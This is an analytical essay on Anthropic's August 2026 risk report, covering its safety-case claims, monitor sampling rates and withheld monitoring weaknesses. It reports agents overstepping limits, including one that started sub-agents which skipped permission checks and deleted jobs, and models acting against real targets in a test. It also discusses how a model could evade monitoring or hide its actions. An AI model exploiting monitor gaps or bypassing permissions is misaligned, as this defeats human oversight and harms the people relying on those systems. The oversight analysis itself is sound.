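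Greenblatt suggests that outsiders might save their loudest protests until the risks are high or the evidence of danger is compelling. This makes sense for campaigners, who can lose their audience by raising the alarm too often. A regulator should start asking for evidence earlier, since it can do so quietly and will need practice at judging it.

He also thinks developers could include a safety case in a risk report for others to criticise. Anthropic's August 2026 report comes close to this.

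### The August report's main argument

Anthropic's 186-page report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. One of its main conclusions is that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model's own bad behaviour rather than a malicious user leads to disaster, is "low". The section on this risk mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

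According to thezvi, Anthropic's "low" rating for these models excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. That makes the claim easier to assess than DeepMind's broader claim about severe harm, but it also means the rating doesn't cover accidents.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: forms it already knows about, unknown forms that appear across many situations, and unknown forms that appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is:

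chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic makes eight numbered claims to show that the total is small. The table lists the six most important, marked the same way as DeepMind's case.

| Claim | Published support | Main gap | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert abilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Models may behave differently when they recognise a test | Summarised |
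| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Accounts of past behaviour | Anthropic's accounts are only a sample of its failures | Summarised |
| 3. Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | About twelve pages on earlier models, training and tests | Outsiders can't check much of the training evidence | Summarised |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular circumstances is low | About two pages, mainly on Anthropic's experience | Little evidence beyond that experience | Asserted |
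| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Details of monitoring and its test results | The monitoring system's specific weaknesses are withheld | Summarised |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Eight routes to catastrophe and the reasoning about them | Ruling out eight routes doesn't rule out a ninth | Shown |

Claim 1 matters most. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. By contrast, Claim 6 is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown misalignment across many situations. If that means slightly better than even odds, dropping Claim 6 would only double or triple one part of the risk.

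Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment someone creates deliberately is low. thezvi argues that the overall risk then can't be "very low". He is right if the overall rating includes deliberate misalignment. If it doesn't, the rating leaves out a risk that a regulator would want to know about.

### Why Anthropic raised its rating

Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" only as a precaution. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the main cause was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards and gave it internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic hadn't yet read the transcripts when it published, so it faced much the same problem as its readers and was sensible to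 be more cautious.

The change may have little practical effect. thezvi doubts that anyone has strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", and unlike OpenAI's High classification, a higher rating doesn't by itself trigger new safeguards.

### Monitoring and its withheld weaknesses

Anthropic argues, as part of its case for Claim 5, that a model would have to plan or attempt a catastrophe many times and that monitoring would catch it at least once. Readers can partly check this because Anthropic published how much of its internal traffic it monitors. The calculation is the same as for a regulator sampling transcripts, if the attempts are independent and the monitor recognises every bad action it samples.

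Anthropic's newer monitor samples 25% of potentially impactful actions from its most common coding tools. At that rate, eleven attempts would give a 95% chance of detection. For most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, the monitor samples 0.2%, so the same chance of detection would take about 1,500 attempts. An older monitor helps by reading the model's output, though not the user's instructions. It covers all extended reasoning from common agent tools and 5% of extended reasoning in other tool use, where a 95% chance of detection would take 59 attempts.

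Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly good for ordinary coding and much weaker elsewhere. Even the good figures are too high, because real monitors miss some problems. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two cases it discarded most of the genuine problems.

Anthropic says its monitoring misses some uses that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. A model that knew the details could make all its attempts where there was no monitoring, and the number of attempts would no longer matter. Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of search indexes and training data, which is a good reason, since a future model could learn them from the public report if it included them.

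As reassurance, Anthropic says Mythos 5 and Model 2 didn't name these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. But a model with strong covert abilities might have hidden its guesses, so this reassurance depends on Claim 1. A METR researcher who attacked the system for three weeks found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, so the withheld weaknesses include some worse than any the researcher found.

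One disclosed incident shows the practical consequences of these gaps. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

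### The redacted incident and the missing review

Anthropic redacted another incident in full, but the public knows it matters because Claude's published review of the misalignment section discusses it. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) quotes Claude's view that the section was honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally. But Claude considered the redacted incident among the most informative about model alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating.

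Claude disclosed its conflict of interest at the start. Any bias probably favoured Claude models, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted. thezvi links the incident to the part of the report on testing the monitors. If he is right, the worry about training data could justify withholding some details, though probably not the whole incident.

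No outside reviewer had assessed the section when Anthropic published it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review. METR published a review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

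A review on these terms has to take Anthropic's account as accurate and can only test whether the argument holds on that basis. METR was able to test the account itself when it caught the miscounted survey answer. Criticism from such a review therefore deserves more weight than agreement, because an argument that fails on the company's own evidence needs no further checking.

The August evidence also had a gap that no reader of the report could have found. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic (2026) says this led it to a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before Anthropic published its February rating.

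### How much weight each reader should give it

On the day of publication, a member of the public could reasonably have given the "low" rating a likelihood ratio of about 2. That would have reduced an initial 20% chance that the risk was materially worse than "low" to about 11%. The ratio is a judgment. Anthropic's many embarrassing admissions are a reason to set it above 1, but the vague labels, the redacted incident and the earlier mistakes are reasons not to set it much higher. On this basis, a company could accept the model for ordinary coding, but it shouldn't give the model unmonitored access to systems where damage would be hard to reverse.

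An auditor who had read the internal report could draw a stronger conclusion. If the redacted incident and the monitoring weaknesses did not undermine the argument, a ratio of about 4 would be fair, and the 20% would fall to about 6%. If they contradicted Claim 1, the auditor should be more worried than before reading the report. Either way, the auditor should limit its opinion to the models and uses that the report covers and state that it relied on Anthropic's account.

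A regulator with the same evidence as the auditor should hold the same belief, but 6% is too high to accept the rating unconditionally when the harm could be catastrophic. The regulator should accept the rating only until the next risk report, due by about February 2027, and demand the original records of the redacted incident. Where monitoring is limited, it should treat the models as over the threshold and require Anthropic to monitor all agents that can reach very sensitive resources. A regulator that can't impose these conditions can still ask for them and publish the answer.

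The most useful single disclosure would be a short account of the redacted incident, without technical details. It should explain what the model tried to do, whether it hid its actions, how Anthropic found out, and whether current models might do the same. A full list of monitoring weaknesses would be too dangerous to publish, and another set of test scores would add little if the models can recognise tests. If monitoring caught the incident quickly and the model hadn't tried to hide it, the public could move its estimate most of the way towards the auditor's 6%. If the model hid its actions and someone discovered them by chance, Claim 1 would be in serious doubt, along with the claims that depend on it.
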